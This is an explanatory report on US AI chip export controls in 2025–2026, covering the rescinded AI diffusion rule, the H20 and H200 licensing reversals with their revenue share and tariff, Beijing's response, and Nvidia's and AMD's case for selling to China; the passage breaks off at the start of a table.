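# AI Labs, Chipmakers and US Chip Export Policy in 2025

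## The export rules at stake and the end of the AI diffusion rule

The US government uses export controls to decide who abroad may buy the chips that train and run AI models. Nvidia designs most of these chips, and AMD, another American company, sells competing ones. Factories in Taiwan make most of them, but the US claims authority over them because their design and manufacture use American technology. Since October 2022, the government has used this authority mainly to keep the most powerful chips out of China.

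US chip export policy changed several times within a few months in 2025. The Trump administration abandoned a worldwide licensing system inherited from the Biden administration. It also stopped Nvidia from selling the H20, a weakened chip, to China, then agreed to allow the sales again and asked for 15 percent of the revenue. Nvidia and AMD wanted to keep selling to China, while Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, wanted stricter controls. OpenAI and the large cloud companies cared most about open access to friendly countries. Each company's potential gains and losses depended on fairly technical points, such as who counts as a Chinese company and whether renting out a chip counts as exporting it.

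### How the controls work

The Export Control Reform Act of 2018 gave the president power over exports and gave the Commerce Department most of the responsibility for carrying it out. Commerce's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) writes the rules, grants or refuses licences and investigates violations. The Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits the executive branch for Congress, described these powers in *U.S. Department of Commerce, Bureau of Industry and Security* (2026). BIS also keeps a list of controlled products. Before exporting a listed product, a seller may need government permission, called an export licence, depending on the country, the buyer and the buyer's intended use.

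The list classifies AI chips mainly by total processing performance (TPP), which is the number of trillions of operations a chip can carry out each second multiplied by the length in bits of the numbers it works on. Nvidia's H100, the standard chip for training large models in 2023 and 2024, performs about 989 trillion operations a second on 16-bit numbers, so its TPP is roughly 15,800. The strictest category starts at 4,800. A second measure, performance density, divides TPP by the area of the chip. A chip with a TPP of only 1,600 falls into the strictest category if its density reaches 5.92. Without this provision, a buyer could assemble the same computing power from many small, efficient chips. A less strict category covers weaker chips and applies to fewer countries.

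A threshold determines only whether a seller needs a licence. Whether the licence is granted depends on a separate review policy, under which officials start from a presumption of approval, start from a presumption of denial, or judge each case on its merits. BIS can change that policy without changing the threshold, as it did in January 2026, when *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026) moved certain chips for China from presumed denial to case-by-case review. According to the Federal Register text, shipments of a product to China and Macau may not exceed half of what the seller ships to customers for use in the United States, and the Chinese buyer must screen out unauthorised remote users.

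BIS can also write to a single company and require a licence for a product that no threshold covers, as it did with the H20 in April 2025. The 2018 act exempts BIS from most of the procedural law that binds other agencies, so a rule can take effect before the public comments on it, and there is little room to challenge it in court. For a chipmaker, persuading officials may therefore matter as much as designing a chip that fits the written limits.

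### The controls on China before 2025

The first broad controls came on 7 October 2022. BIS required licences to export advanced chips, and computers containing them, to China, and restricted the machines China could use to make such chips itself. BIS said it was worried that the Chinese military and security services would use the chips for weapons design, faster military decisions and mass surveillance. Nvidia responded with versions for China that had slower connections to other chips. A year later, in *Implementation of Additional Export Controls* (2023) and a companion rule, BIS changed the technical limits to cover those versions and extended the controls to more countries. From 17 November 2023, sellers also needed a licence for any buyer with headquarters or an ultimate parent company in Macau or a country under a US arms embargo, such as China, wherever the buyer took delivery.

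### What the AI diffusion rule would have done

All of this dealt with small numbers of chips going to a few destinations, but in its last days in office the Biden administration turned to the large numbers going everywhere else. BIS's *Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion* (2025), published in the Federal Register on 15 January 2025, was based on the observation that training the most capable models takes very large clusters of chips, so a government that controls where the clusters are has some control over who can build such models. BIS also pointed to reports that Chinese companies had bought restricted chips through subsidiaries in countries without controls. But it also argued that trusted foreign buyers needed large numbers of chips, and that American developers might have to build abroad to stay ahead.

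BIS required a licence to export advanced chips to any country, then made exceptions depending on where the buyer was based, which created three tiers.

The first tier consisted of the United States and 18 partners: Australia, Belgium, Canada, Denmark, Finland, France, Germany, Ireland, Italy, Japan, the Netherlands, New Zealand, Norway, South Korea, Spain, Sweden, Taiwan and the United Kingdom. Companies based there could keep buying chips without a licence if they certified, among other things, that they would not resell them to outsiders or rent outsiders enough computing power to train a frontier model. BIS chose these places because their governments had measures against diversion (the movement of controlled chips to forbidden buyers) and their firms could use advanced AI in the common interest.

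China and the other arms-embargoed countries, together with Macau, made up the third tier. The existing restrictions on them stayed in place, with a presumption of denial for license applications.

All other countries fell into the second tier, including many American allies. Poland, Portugal, Israel, Switzerland and Singapore were all in it. The first tier left out 19 of NATO's 32 members. Buyers in second-tier countries had four routes to advanced chips. The table converts the TPP figures for these routes into H100s, at about 15,800 TPP each.

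| Route into the second tier | Who could use it | Limit | Rough equivalent in H100s |
|---|---|---|---|
| Small-order exemption | Any buyer without a parent in the third tier | 26.9 million TPP per buyer per year | 1,700 |
| Ordinary licence | Buyers without validated status | 790 million TPP per country, in total, for 2025 to 2027 | 50,000 |
| National validated end user | Data-centre owners that accepted security conditions | 633 million TPP per company and country in early 2025, rising to 5,064 million in 2027 | 40,000, rising to 320,000 |
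| Universal validated end user | Companies based in the first tier | At most 25 percent of a company's AI computing power outside the first tier, and 7 percent in any one country there | No fixed number |

The small-order exemption covered fairly large purchases. An order of 1,700 H100s cost roughly $40 million, or about $23,500 a chip, and did not count against the country's cap. A university or an ordinary company could have bought the chips it needed without applying for permission, though the exporter had to notify BIS of all but the smallest shipments.

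Larger buyers were subject to the country cap. The government could double it to 100,000 chips over three years for a country that gave adequate security assurances, but even that is not much for a country that hopes to host an AI industry. To exceed the cap, a company needed validated status. By 2027 a single validated company could have held more than six times its host country's default allowance, and its chips would not have counted against that allowance. BIS set the limits for validated companies about 12 months, or one chip generation, behind the cluster size it expected frontier training to need, and it wrote that the caps should encourage buyers to seek validation.

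To be validated, the owner of the chips had to pass a review by several US departments, disclose business ties with governments and militaries in the third tier, and meet standards for cybersecurity and the physical security of the site. If a different company ran the machines, it needed validation too. American cloud companies using the universal route also had to keep at least half of their AI computing power in the United States.

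The remaining part of the rule covered model weights, the numbers that a model acquires in training and that hold most of its value. Anyone who copies the weights has the model, and they can be sent abroad electronically without passing through customs. For the first time, BIS required a licence to export weights, but only for closed models, whose developers keep the weights private, and only if training took more than 10²⁶ operations. The rule exempted models with published weights. It also exempted ordinary use over the internet, so a company in Warsaw or Tel Aviv could have kept using an American model as before.

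### The rescission of 13 May 2025

BIS had given companies until 15 May 2025 to comply with most of the rule. On 13 May, in *Department of Commerce Announces Rescission of Biden-Era Artificial Intelligence Diffusion Rule* (2025), a short press release, it said that it was rescinding the rule. Jeffery Kessler, the under secretary in charge of BIS, had told enforcement officials not to enforce it. BIS promised to formalize the rescission in a regulation and to issue a replacement rule later.

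BIS said the rule would have stifled American innovation with burdensome requirements and damaged relations with dozens of countries by "downgrading them to second-tier status". The list of countries clearly supports the second complaint. The first is harder to judge, since BIS didn't estimate the cost and no company ever had to bear it. Neither complaint was an argument for selling more to China. Kessler promised to share American AI with trusted countries while keeping it from adversaries, which was consistent with the aims of the abandoned rule.

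Three guidance documents came out on the same day, and all tended towards stricter treatment of China. The law firm Akin Gump reviewed them in *BIS Rescinds AI Diffusion Rule and Issues New Guidance* (2025).

One warning concerned Huawei, the Chinese company whose Ascend processors are the main domestic alternative to Nvidia's. BIS reasoned that Huawei had probably designed or produced them with American software or equipment, and without the necessary permission. Anyone who bought or used an Ascend 910B, 910C or 910D therefore risked breaking US law, even outside the United States, unless they did so only to take the chip apart and test it. If buyers in third countries heeded the warning, it would also protect Nvidia's market there.

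Another dealt with training Chinese AI models on American chips. BIS warned that a licence might be needed when a seller, or a data centre that already owned the chips, knew they would be used to train models for a company based in China or another arms-embargoed country. This applied only if the seller or operator also knew that the model would serve weapons of mass destruction or military intelligence, which a cloud company renting chips to a Chinese internet firm would seldom know.

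The guidance on diversion listed warning signs of smuggling and the checks exporters should make on new customers, especially data centres outside a core group of allies. A customer's refusal to answer questions was itself a warning sign. BIS was describing good practice and created no new licence requirement.

The White House set out its preferred replacement for the old framework in its AI Action Plan of July 2025. The chapter on international policy called for the government to help American companies sell complete packages of chips, software and models to allies, which supporters call exporting the American AI stack. It also called for the government to explore features that reveal a chip's location, check more often on how foreign buyers use their chips, close gaps in the controls on chipmaking equipment and press allies to adopt matching controls. The plan did not include country caps.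 Both camps in the industry could cite parts of it to support their positions.

### Eighteen months of legal limbo

The press release did not legally repeal the rule, and no repeal followed for a year and a half. BIS did make one attempt. *BIS Withdraws AI Action Plan Final Rule* (2026), a Chemical Facility Security News blog post based on the official docket, reports that on 26 February 2026 BIS sent a final rule called "AI Action Plan Implementation" to the White House office that reviews regulations, and had withdrawn it by 13 March. The blog's author could find no public explanation from BIS.

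By then Senator Elizabeth Warren, a Democrat, had asked GAO whether the 2025 press release was itself a rule that Commerce should have submitted to Congress. Commerce replied that it had only begun rescinding the diffusion rule, which would remain in the Code of Federal Regulations until the process was complete. It had described the rescission as "announced" in the web version of the release but "initiated" in the PDF version. In its decision of 12 May 2026, GAO accepted that the repeal was still only a plan. But it found that the order not to enforce the diffusion rule was itself a rule, because it changed the obligations of every company the diffusion rule covered. Commerce should therefore have sent the order to Congress, which could then have voted to overturn it.

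GAO cannot compel an agency to act, but its decision confirmed that the diffusion rule was still law a year after its supposed end. The law firm Pillsbury observed that companies had to judge for themselves the risk of ignoring the rule.

For the strongest chips, the diffusion rule had moved the 2023 licence requirement for Chinese-owned companies abroad into its own worldwide requirement. Once BIS stopped enforcing the worldwide requirement, sellers could reasonably ask whether they still needed a licence to supply, for example, a Malaysian subsidiary of a Chinese internet company. On 31 May 2026, BIS said in *Guidance Regarding Enforcement of License Requirements for Advanced Computing Items* (2026) that they did, because the older requirement dated from November 2023 and had applied all along. Data centres that already held such chips could keep using them until further notice.

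Observers disagreed over whether this closed a loophole or restated the law. *What does Washington's latest AI chip guidance mean for Chinese tech firms?* (Liu, 2026) reported that Beijing criticised the move, while lawyers told the South China Morning Post that it was more a clarification than a new curb. The law firm Crowell & Moring took a similar view in *BIS Confirms Advanced Chip License Requirements Extend to D:5 and Macau-Headquartered Entities* (2026), and traced the ambiguity to how the administration had rolled back the diffusion rule. Tom's Hardware's *US closes loophole* repeated an estimate that Chinese subsidiaries had bought hundreds of thousands of chips in this way. The estimate comes from a single source who spoke to the South China Morning Post, so it shows at most that the gap may have been large.

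### The rules in December 2026

BIS formally withdrew most of the diffusion rule on 19 November 2026, when it published an interim final rule in the Federal Register. According to the law firm Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026), BIS removed the control on model weights and several of the licence exceptions. It kept an exception for companies that make or develop chips, as well as the worldwide reach of American authority over chips that foreign factories produce with US technology.

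The new rule was mainly about rented chips. BIS had said in 2009, and again in 2014, that selling computing power over the internet was not an export, as the law firm Wiley explained in *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Remote Access to Supercomputing Capabilities* (2026). A Chinese company that could not buy Nvidia's best chips could therefore rent them in a data centre in a country such as Malaysia. Under the new rule, a seller needs a licence if it knows that the chips will go into a data centre that provides more than 12 million TPP to companies based in China or another arms-embargoed country, or to their subsidiaries. That is only about 760 H100s, and BIS combines the totals of linked data centres. Operators that already serve such customers above the limit have 90 days, until mid-February 2027, to obtain a licence or face restrictions on future supplies.

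BIS also restored the licence requirements that had applied to a longer list of countries before 2025 and added Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Brazil and Thailand, citing the risk of diversion. Buyers in those five countries can qualify for an exemption if they have an American parent company.

BIS (2026) announced that the Treasury and the National Security Council had written the rule and directed its release. Stan (2026) reported in *US curbs China's remote access to AI chips in overseas data centres* that a fellow at the Council on Foreign Relations, a think tank, had never seen a BIS rule written outside BIS. A week before the announcement, Jensen Huang had resigned as Nvidia's chief executive after scrutiny of his ties to a former head of Megaspeed, a Singapore company suspected of diverting Nvidia chips to China, according to Tang (2026) in *AI chip export restrictions target China's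 access to U.S. technology*.

The administration has returned to some of the diffusion rule's concerns, but without fixed quotas for each country. The most important factors are now who owns the buyer and who uses the chips. An ordinary company in Poland or Portugal can buy advanced chips without a licence, as it could before January 2025. A similar company in Singapore needs a licence unless an exception applies.

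## The H20 reversal and the 15 percent revenue share

The Trump administration stopped Nvidia's last large sales of AI chips to China a month before it abandoned the diffusion rule. These sales were mainly of the H20, which Nvidia had designed to fit under the October 2023 limits. Its TPP is about 2,370, and the less strict category of controlled chips begins at 2,400. But Nvidia kept the chip's memory fast, and a model answering users spends much of its time fetching data from memory. The H20 was therefore better at running models than its TPP suggests.

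### The licence requirement of April 2025

On 9 April 2025 the US government told Nvidia that it needed a licence to sell the H20 to China, and on 14 April it added that the requirement would last indefinitely. The requirement also covered any chip that matched the H20's memory bandwidth, the speed of its connections to other chips, or a combination of the two, according to a later quarterly filing (Nvidia 2026). AMD now also needed a licence for its MI308, a cut-down version of its main AI chip.

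Both companies held chips that few buyers outside China wanted. Nvidia first estimated the cost at up to $5.5 billion, then took a charge of $4.5 billion for excess inventory and for supplies it had already agreed to buy. The charge was about a tenth of its revenue that quarter. Its gross margin, the share of revenue left after production costs, was 61 percent that quarter and recovered to 72.4 percent in the next, Fortune (2025) reported. AMD, whose AI chip business was far smaller than Nvidia's, took a charge of about $800 million and expected to lose about $1.5 billion in revenue over the year.

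### From the ban to the August licences

Jensen Huang, then Nvidia's chief executive, had already lobbied Trump in person. In early April he attended a dinner at Mar-a-Lago, Trump's Florida club, and NPR reported on 9 April that after the dinner the White House had shelved its plan to restrict the H20. The government told Nvidia about the licence requirement that same day, so any reprieve lasted only a few days.

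Huang met Trump again at the White House on 10 July. On 14 July Nvidia announced that it was applying to sell the H20 in China again and that the government had assured the company it would grant the licences. AMD then said that the Commerce Department would move its MI308 applications forward for review.

The licences took almost another month. Huang returned to the White House on 6 August, and BIS began issuing H20 licences two days later, according to the Financial Times. On 10 August the newspaper reported that Nvidia and AMD had agreed to give the government 15 percent of their revenue from the licensed chips. Trump confirmed the agreement the next day. He told reporters that he had asked Huang for 20 percent and that Huang had talked him down to 15.

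The timing suggests that Huang's meetings mattered, but it doesn't show how much, because the United States and China were negotiating over trade in the same months and those negotiations included the H20.

### The administration's reasons

In April the stated reason was national security. Nvidia told investors the government was worried that Chinese buyers might use the chips in a supercomputer or divert them to one. A Commerce spokesman said the department was acting on the president's directive to protect national and economic security. Howard Lutnick, the commerce secretary, had argued similarly at his confirmation hearing in January, shortly after the Chinese company DeepSeek released a model that rivalled American ones. He complained that Nvidia's chips had helped DeepSeek and said China should stop using American tools to compete with America.

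By July senior officials were defending the sales, with several different arguments.

Lutnick now told CNBC that the H20 was only Nvidia's "fourth best" chip. He wanted to sell China enough for its developers to become "addicted" to American technology. David Sacks, the White House AI adviser, focused more on Huawei. He argued that if American companies stayed out of China, Huawei would have a huge home market to itself and could use the income to compete abroad. Trump called the H20 "obsolete" at his August press conference and said that Huawei already had a similar chip.

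Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent instead described the ban as a "negotiating chip" that the administration had used in trade talks with China in Geneva and London. Lutnick also connected the reversal to those talks, in which the United States wanted China to resume exports of rare-earth magnets. China had restricted exports of these magnets, which carmakers and weapons manufacturers depend on, in April.

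The first two arguments, as officials stated them, are hard to reconcile. Developers don't become addicted to an obsolete product, and Chinese companies would not spend billions of dollars on one. A more careful version of the argument is that the H20 was old by American standards but could still compete with what Chinese companies could buy at home, so it might have been weak enough to be safe and good enough to keep Chinese developers using Nvidia's software. Whether a chip can be both depends on how much it adds to China's AI and military capabilities, which is a separate dispute.

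None of this explains why the administration changed its mind between April and July. The chip had not changed, and officials did not say publicly why the supercomputer no longer worried them. The trade talks had progressed, so Bessent's explanation fits the timing of the reversal best. It fits the ban less well, because the government imposed the licence requirement a month before the Geneva talks, and Bessent called it a bargaining tool only after the administration had traded it away. The requirement may have started as a security measure that the administration later decided to give up as a concession.

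### The terms of the revenue share

Under the arrangement, BIS would license sales of the H20 and MI308 to particular Chinese customers, and the seller would pay the government 15 percent of the revenue from those sales. The White House press secretary, Karoline Leavitt, said on 12 August that the Commerce Department was still working out the mechanics and legality. Bessent suggested using the money to pay down the national debt and called the arrangement a "beta test" that the government might extend to other industries.

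Nvidia described the arrangement more cautiously. On its *Q2 2026 Earnings Call* (2025), held on 27 August, finance chief Colette Kress told investors that officials had "expressed an expectation" of receiving 15 percent of the revenue. (Nvidia's financial years run almost a year ahead of the calendar.) The government had not published a regulation requiring the payment. A few Chinese customers had received licences, but Nvidia had not yet shipped anything under them.

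Kress estimated that Nvidia could sell $2 billion to $5 billion of H20s in the quarter from August to October if the political problems went away. The government's share would have been $300 million to $750 million, or $1.2 billion to $3 billion over a year at the same pace.

The government's 15 percent is taken from revenue, before production costs, so it would consume a larger share of Nvidia's gross profit. At the company's overall gross margin of 72.4 percent, $100 of sales leaves $72.40 after those costs, and the government would take $15 of that, or about a fifth. Nvidia would still have earned far more by selling the chips on these terms than by leaving them in a warehouse, particularly as it had already written most of them off.

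Members of Congress from both parties objected. John Moolenaar, the Republican chairman of the House committee on competition with China, warned against giving the government an incentive to approve sales that strengthen Chinese AI. Raja Krishnamoorthi, the committee's senior Democrat, said the arrangement put a price on national security. They had a good point. A payment to the Treasury doesn't reduce any danger the H20 poses in Chinese hands, and if the chip is harmless, the security law gives no reason to hold it back until the seller pays. The administration's implicit answer was that permission to sell is valuable and taxpayers should get part of the value. That principle is reasonable for broadcasting frequencies or oil fields, but officials are supposed to judge each export licence on its risks, and a share of the revenue rewards them for approving more.

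### Doubts about its legality

The Constitution forbids Congress to tax goods "exported from any State", and the Supreme Court has applied this ban strictly. In United States v. IBM (1996), it barred the government from collecting a general tax on insurance premiums when the insurance covered exports. In United States v. United States Shoe Corporation (1998), it unanimously held that a harbour maintenance charge of 0.125 percent of a cargo's value was a tax when it fell on exports. The justices rejected the government's claim that the charge was a fee for using ports, because the amount depended on the cargo's value and not on how much the exporter used the port.

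The 15 percent share looks vulnerable under that test because it rises with the value of the sale, regardless of what BIS spends on processing the licence.

The government could have defended the payments as part of a bargain, not a tax, because Nvidia and AMD agreed to them. But the companies needed the licences, and courts are often suspicious when the government offers a benefit on condition that someone gives up a constitutional protection. The better defence is that many of these chips could go straight from factories in Taiwan to China without entering the United States. Such chips are arguably not exported "from any State", even though American export law covers them.

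The Export Control Reform Act of 2018 was also a problem because it prohibits any fee in connection with the submission, processing or consideration of a licence application. Officials could argue that a share of later sales is not a fee for an application, but that argument is weak if BIS would have refused or delayed the licence without the promise to pay.

A court might never have had to rule on the revenue share, because the companies with the clearest right to sue were the ones that would pay it, and they wanted the licences. A competitor or a member of Congress would have struggled to show the direct injury that federal courts require. Nvidia nevertheless warned investors in its August 2025 filing that a government request for a percentage of revenue could expose it to litigation and put it at a disadvantage against competitors that paid nothing.

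### Beijing discourages purchases

The dispute remained largely theoretical for Nvidia because the Chinese government discouraged companies from buying the H20.

On 31 July 2025, about two weeks after the US government promised the licences, China's internet regulator summoned Nvidia to explain whether the H20 contained "backdoors", hidden features that would let outsiders track or disable it. Nvidia denied that its chips had any backdoors. Members of Congress had proposed requiring chipmakers to build location tracking into advanced chips, and Nvidia later told investors that these proposals had led China's government to question the H20 in public. In August, Bloomberg reported that Chinese authorities had advised companies against using the H20, especially for government work. The Financial Times reported that Lutnick's remark about addiction had offended senior officials in Beijing.

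In September, China's antitrust regulator added to the pressure by announcing a preliminary finding that Nvidia had broken the terms on which China approved its purchase of Mellanox, an Israeli networking company. According to Nvidia, the regulator objected that the company had discriminated against Chinese customers by offering them degraded products. US export controls had required Nvidia to degrade the products it offered in China.

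In Nvidia's *Q3 2026 Earnings Call* (2025), on 19 November, Kress reported H20 sales of about $50 million for the quarter. The company had thought $2 billion to $5 billion possible. She said large orders "never materialized", which she blamed on geopolitics and growing competition in China. She did not name the buyers, but even if all the chips went to China under a licence, the 15 percent revenue share would have been about $7.5 million. In August 2026, Nvidia wrote that Beijing had restricted the licensed sales and that the company had been unable to sell its H20 inventory.

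AMD did better than Nvidia. Its chief executive, Lisa Su, said in December 2025 that the company had licences for some MI308s and was prepared to pay the 15 percent. AMD then reported about $390 million of MI308 sales to China for the last quarter of 2025, and the government's share would have been about $59 million. Chinese buyers were evidently still able to import some American AI chips. Nvidia was better known, and Chinese regulators had criticised it, not AMD, by name, which may explain part of the difference.

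Beijing's reaction counted against the theory that easy access to American chips would keep China dependent on them. American officials had said on television that they wanted this dependence, and a government that already wanted its own chip industry had good reason to resist. The Chinese government was holding companies back from buying Nvidia's chips, so its reaction didn't show that the companies themselves had lost interest. The next round of licences made the government's role much clearer.

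### The H200 and the 25 percent tariff

Trump met the Chinese president, Xi Jinping, in South Korea on 30 October 2025. On 8 December he announced on social media that Nvidia could sell the H200 to approved customers in China and that the United States would receive 25 percent. He said the same approach would apply to AMD and Intel, but that Nvidia's newer Blackwell chips and forthcoming Rubin chips would be excluded. Trump argued that the policy would support American jobs and protect national security, and he blamed the Biden administration for making companies spend billions on degraded products that nobody wanted.

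This went well beyond the July decision. The H200 has more memory than the H100 and the same TPP, which is nearly seven times the H20's. Officials could no longer defend the sale by calling the chip obsolete or Nvidia's fourth best. They had to rely on the argument about dependence and on American companies having moved on to faster chips.

The arrangement took legal form in January 2026, when BIS introduced case-by-case review for chips with a TPP below 21,000 and memory bandwidth below 6,500 gigabytes a second. The H200 is well within both limits. Among other conditions, chips had to be independently tested in the United States before they could go to China. The day after BIS announced the change, Trump signed a proclamation putting a 25 percent tariff on certain advanced chips entering the country. He did so under Section 232 of the Trade Expansion Act of 1962, which lets the president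 restrict imports that threaten national security.

The two measures work together:

1. A factory in Taiwan makes an H200 for a licensed Chinese customer.
2. Nvidia brings the chip into the United States for inspection, because the licence requires it.
3. Customs collects 25 percent on the chip as an import.
4. The chip leaves for China, and the government charges nothing on the export.

The tariff avoids the most obvious objections to the revenue share because it is an import duty under a statute that provides for import duties, rather than a fee that BIS charges for a licence. The change suggests that government lawyers took those objections seriously, though the administration did not say so. The proclamation exempts chips meant for American data centres and several other domestic uses, so the tariff falls mainly on chips that enter the country before being re-exported. An exporter could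 still argue that this is an export tax collected at import, but it would have to be willing to sue, which was already unlikely under the first arrangement.

Nvidia itself bore the cost of the 25 percent tariff, which Trump had presented as money for the United States from sales to China. The company reported in August 2026 that it had been unable to pass any of the tariff on to its customers and did not expect to do so in future.

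### H200 sales by late 2026

The H200 licences at first had much the same result as the H20 licences. From February 2026, the US government allowed Nvidia to ship small amounts to specific Chinese customers, and the Chinese government again restricted the purchases. Nvidia took another charge, of $0.4 billion, for H200s and supplies it no longer expected to use. By May, the US government had approved ten Chinese buyers, including Alibaba, Tencent and ByteDance, the owner of TikTok.

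Beijing then relaxed its position slightly. In July, The Information reported that Chinese officials had told several companies they could buy limited numbers of H200s for training models, perhaps fewer than 200,000 in total. Officials wanted the companies to use Chinese processors where possible for inference (running trained models). The first deliveries went to ByteDance and Tencent, according to Tom's Hardware's *First Nvidia H200 shipments reach China, ByteDance and Tencent take deliveries*, but most of the licensed chips had to stay in Hong Kong, which lacks the electricity to run them.

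Nvidia's shipments of H200-generation chips to China brought in under $890 million in the quarter that ended in July, less than 1 percent of its data-centre revenue. The company was still so unsure of the market that it forecast no data-centre revenue from China for the following quarter (Stan, 2026, *Nvidia ships first H200 chips to China, but expects no data-centre revenue*), but it sold $2.4 billion there. Kress, who had just replaced Huang as interim chief executive, gave that figure on a call on 17 November 2026 and announced that Nvidia had stopped shipping the licensed chips (AsiaOne, 2026, *Nvidia stops shipping US-approved AI chips to China*).

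The table applies the government's stated percentage to the sales that Nvidia reported.

| Nvidia quarter ending | Chip | Reported sales | Government's percentage | Approximate amount |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| July 2025 | H20 | None under the China licences | 15 | $0 |
| October 2025 | H20 | $50 million, buyers not named | 15 | $7.5 million at most |
| July 2026 | H200 generation | Under $890 million | 25 | Under $223 million |
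| October 2026 | H200 generation | $2.4 billion | 25 | $600 million |

The amounts for 2026 are rough. Customs charges the tariff on a chip's declared value when it enters the United States, which may differ from the price the Chinese customer pays, and Nvidia may also have paid the tariff on chips it then failed to sell. Even so, the four quarters total only about $830 million. The $300 million to $750 million a quarter implied by the H20 forecast was realistic in only one quarter, when the chip was much stronger and the percentage was higher.

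Kress did not say why Nvidia had stopped or whether it would start again. The new BIS rule on rented chips may have played a part, since Morrison Foerster noted that BIS had filed it for public inspection the day before her announcement. But the rule does not obviously affect sales that BIS had already licensed. Deccan Chronicle's *Nvidia Stops Selling AI Chips to China Despite US Approval* (2026) quotes Harvey Jones, the new chair of Nvidia's board, speaking more generally of national security "making major changes in our marketplace".

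Beijing's restrictions are a simpler explanation. Eleven days before the call, AsiaOne's *Nvidia chips pile up in Hong Kong as China withholds import approval* (2026) reported that about 600,000 H200s were waiting in Hong Kong because China had not approved imports on a large scale. One source said several big internet companies had received about 10,000 each.

The figure of 600,000, which comes from two unnamed people, is hard to reconcile with Nvidia's accounts. Nvidia's reported sales for the two quarters total less than $3.3 billion. At $25,000 a chip, that would pay for about 130,000 H200s, while 600,000 would cost $15 billion. Either the estimate is too high or Nvidia has not recorded most of the chips in Hong Kong as licensed sales. The second possibility would raise the question of whether those chips were exported legally, because US export law treats Hong Kong as part of China and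 a seller needs a licence to send an H200 there.

Licensed chips sat in storage across the border even though demand in mainland China was clearly strong. By the end of October, a server with eight H200s cost more than 6 million yuan on the unofficial market there, about three times the price a year earlier, according to one of AsiaOne's sources. Servers with the banned Blackwell chips cost more than 20 million yuan.

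ByteDance, Alibaba and Tencent had also reportedly ordered more than 3 million of Nvidia's RTX Pro 5500 graphics cards, which are weaker and need no licence. Their combined list price was above $35 billion, more than ten times what Nvidia earned from licensed H200-generation sales in the two quarters. The cards don't have to pass through the United States for inspection, so the government would collect no tariff on those shipped directly from Asian factories to China.

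## Nvidia and AMD: the case for selling to China

Nvidia and AMD argued throughout 2025 that keeping American chips out of China would do the United States more harm than good. In their view, China will build AI either way. If it can't get American chips, its developers will learn to use Huawei's, Huawei will earn the money, and American companies will have less to spend on research. Nvidia made this case far more often than AMD, mostly through Jensen Huang.

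### Nvidia's attack on the diffusion rule

Nvidia's campaign began with an attack on the diffusion rule, which mainly affected countries other than China. On 13 January 2025, a week before Trump took office, Ned Finkle, the company's vice president of government affairs, wrote on Nvidia's blog that the rule was a "regulatory morass" that the Biden administration had drafted in secret. He said it was presented as an anti-China measure but would do nothing for security, partly because it covered technology already found in gaming PCs. He also praised the first Trump administration for laying the foundation of America's success in AI, and looked forward to a return to its policies.

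The point about gaming PCs was weak. Under the small-order exemption, a buyer could have imported about 5,000 of Nvidia's RTX 4090 gaming cards a year without a licence, even though the card exceeds the strictest TPP threshold. The praise was also selective. Finkle credited the first Trump administration with sharing American technology with the world, but that administration put Huawei on a trade blacklist in 2019 and then stopped foreign factories from using American equipment to make Huawei's chips.

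### Why Nvidia thinks the controls backfire

On 28 May, after the government stopped the H20 sales, Huang told analysts on Nvidia's *Q1 2026 Earnings Call* (2025) that China already had AI and that the question was whether it would run on American platforms. He said US policy assumed China could not make AI chips, and that this assumption was now "clearly wrong".

In an April 2026 interview with the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel, Huang explained why weaker chips might be enough for China. A data centre can make up for weaker chips by using more of them, though it then needs more electricity. Huang said that China had plenty of electricity and empty data centres, and that Huawei could already link many chips made with an older process into one supercomputer. If so, controls would make Chinese AI more expensive without preventing it. He made the same argument even about Claude Mythos, the Anthropic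 model whose hacking ability had led the company to restrict its release that month. He said its training had taken a "fairly mundane" amount of computing power, which China had in abundance.

The argument also involves CUDA, Nvidia's programming platform. Nvidia originally designed its chips to draw computer graphics, and in 2007 it released CUDA so that programmers could use them for other calculations. The platform includes an extended version of C++, a compiler that turns programs into instructions for the chip, and libraries of ready-made routines. Some of these routines multiply the large tables of numbers inside a neural network, and others move data between thousands of chips. Nvidia supports CUDA only on its own hardware.

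Most AI developers rarely write CUDA code. They use a framework such as PyTorch, which calls Nvidia's libraries and can also call another chipmaker's. But the developers of large models usually add hand-tuned code to speed up training, and they have to rewrite and test that code before using a different chip. Small differences in how two chips round numbers can also disrupt a training run that costs millions of dollars. Fewer programmers know Huawei's own platform, CANN, so a developer who runs into trouble with it has fewer people to ask.

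A platform becomes more useful as more people use it, and Huang thinks Chinese developers are too numerous to give up. On the August 2025 earnings call, Nvidia told analysts that about half of the world's AI researchers were in China and that most of the leading open-source models came from there. Companies worldwide download those models. If a Chinese developer tunes its model for Huawei's chips, a company in Brazil that wants to run the model has a reason to buy Huawei's chips too. A ban on sales to China could therefore reduce Nvidia's sales in markets where it is free to sell. In an excerpt from the Patel interview, *Jensen Huang Makes the Case for Selling Chips to China* (2026), Huang said it would be a "horrible outcome for our nation" if DeepSeek's next model ran best on Huawei.

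Huang also argued, as Sacks did, that the controls finance Huawei. Designing a chip costs about the same whether the company sells a thousand or a million, so a large protected home market helps Huawei pay for its next design. At a press conference in Taipei in May 2025, Huang called the controls a failure and said that Nvidia's share of the Chinese market had fallen from 95 percent to 50 percent in four years. In the October interview that Ma (2025) reported, he put the share at zero and warned that policies meant to hurt China could hurt America more. His historical example was telecoms equipment, where American exports collapsed as Huawei grew. It isn't a very good example, because Western companies sold telephone equipment in China for years while Huawei grew there.

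The last argument is that sales to China bring money to the United States. In Stratechery's *An Interview with Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang About Chip Controls*, published in May 2025, Huang said that the H20 ban had cost Nvidia $15 billion in sales and the US government perhaps $3 billion in taxes. He also argued that profits from sales to China help an American company stay ahead.

### AMD's milder version

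Lisa Su, AMD's chief executive, made a similar case more cautiously. She told the Senate commerce committee on 8 May 2025 that the industry understood the need to protect national security. But if American technology could not spread abroad, she said, other technology would take its place, even if it was not as good today. She asked for a balance and did not call the controls a failure.

AMD cannot use the argument about CUDA in the same way, because CUDA is one of its main obstacles. Huang treats developers' attachment to CUDA as an American asset, but for AMD it mostly means lost customers. AMD's software platform, ROCm, is open source, and the company has spent years making it easier for developers to move their programs away from Nvidia. Both companies can still say they would rather see a Chinese developer buy from an American competitor than from Huawei.

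### How much money was at stake

China mattered to both companies, but the totals for all their products overstate what the April 2025 licence requirement put at risk.

| | Nvidia | AMD |
|---|---|---|
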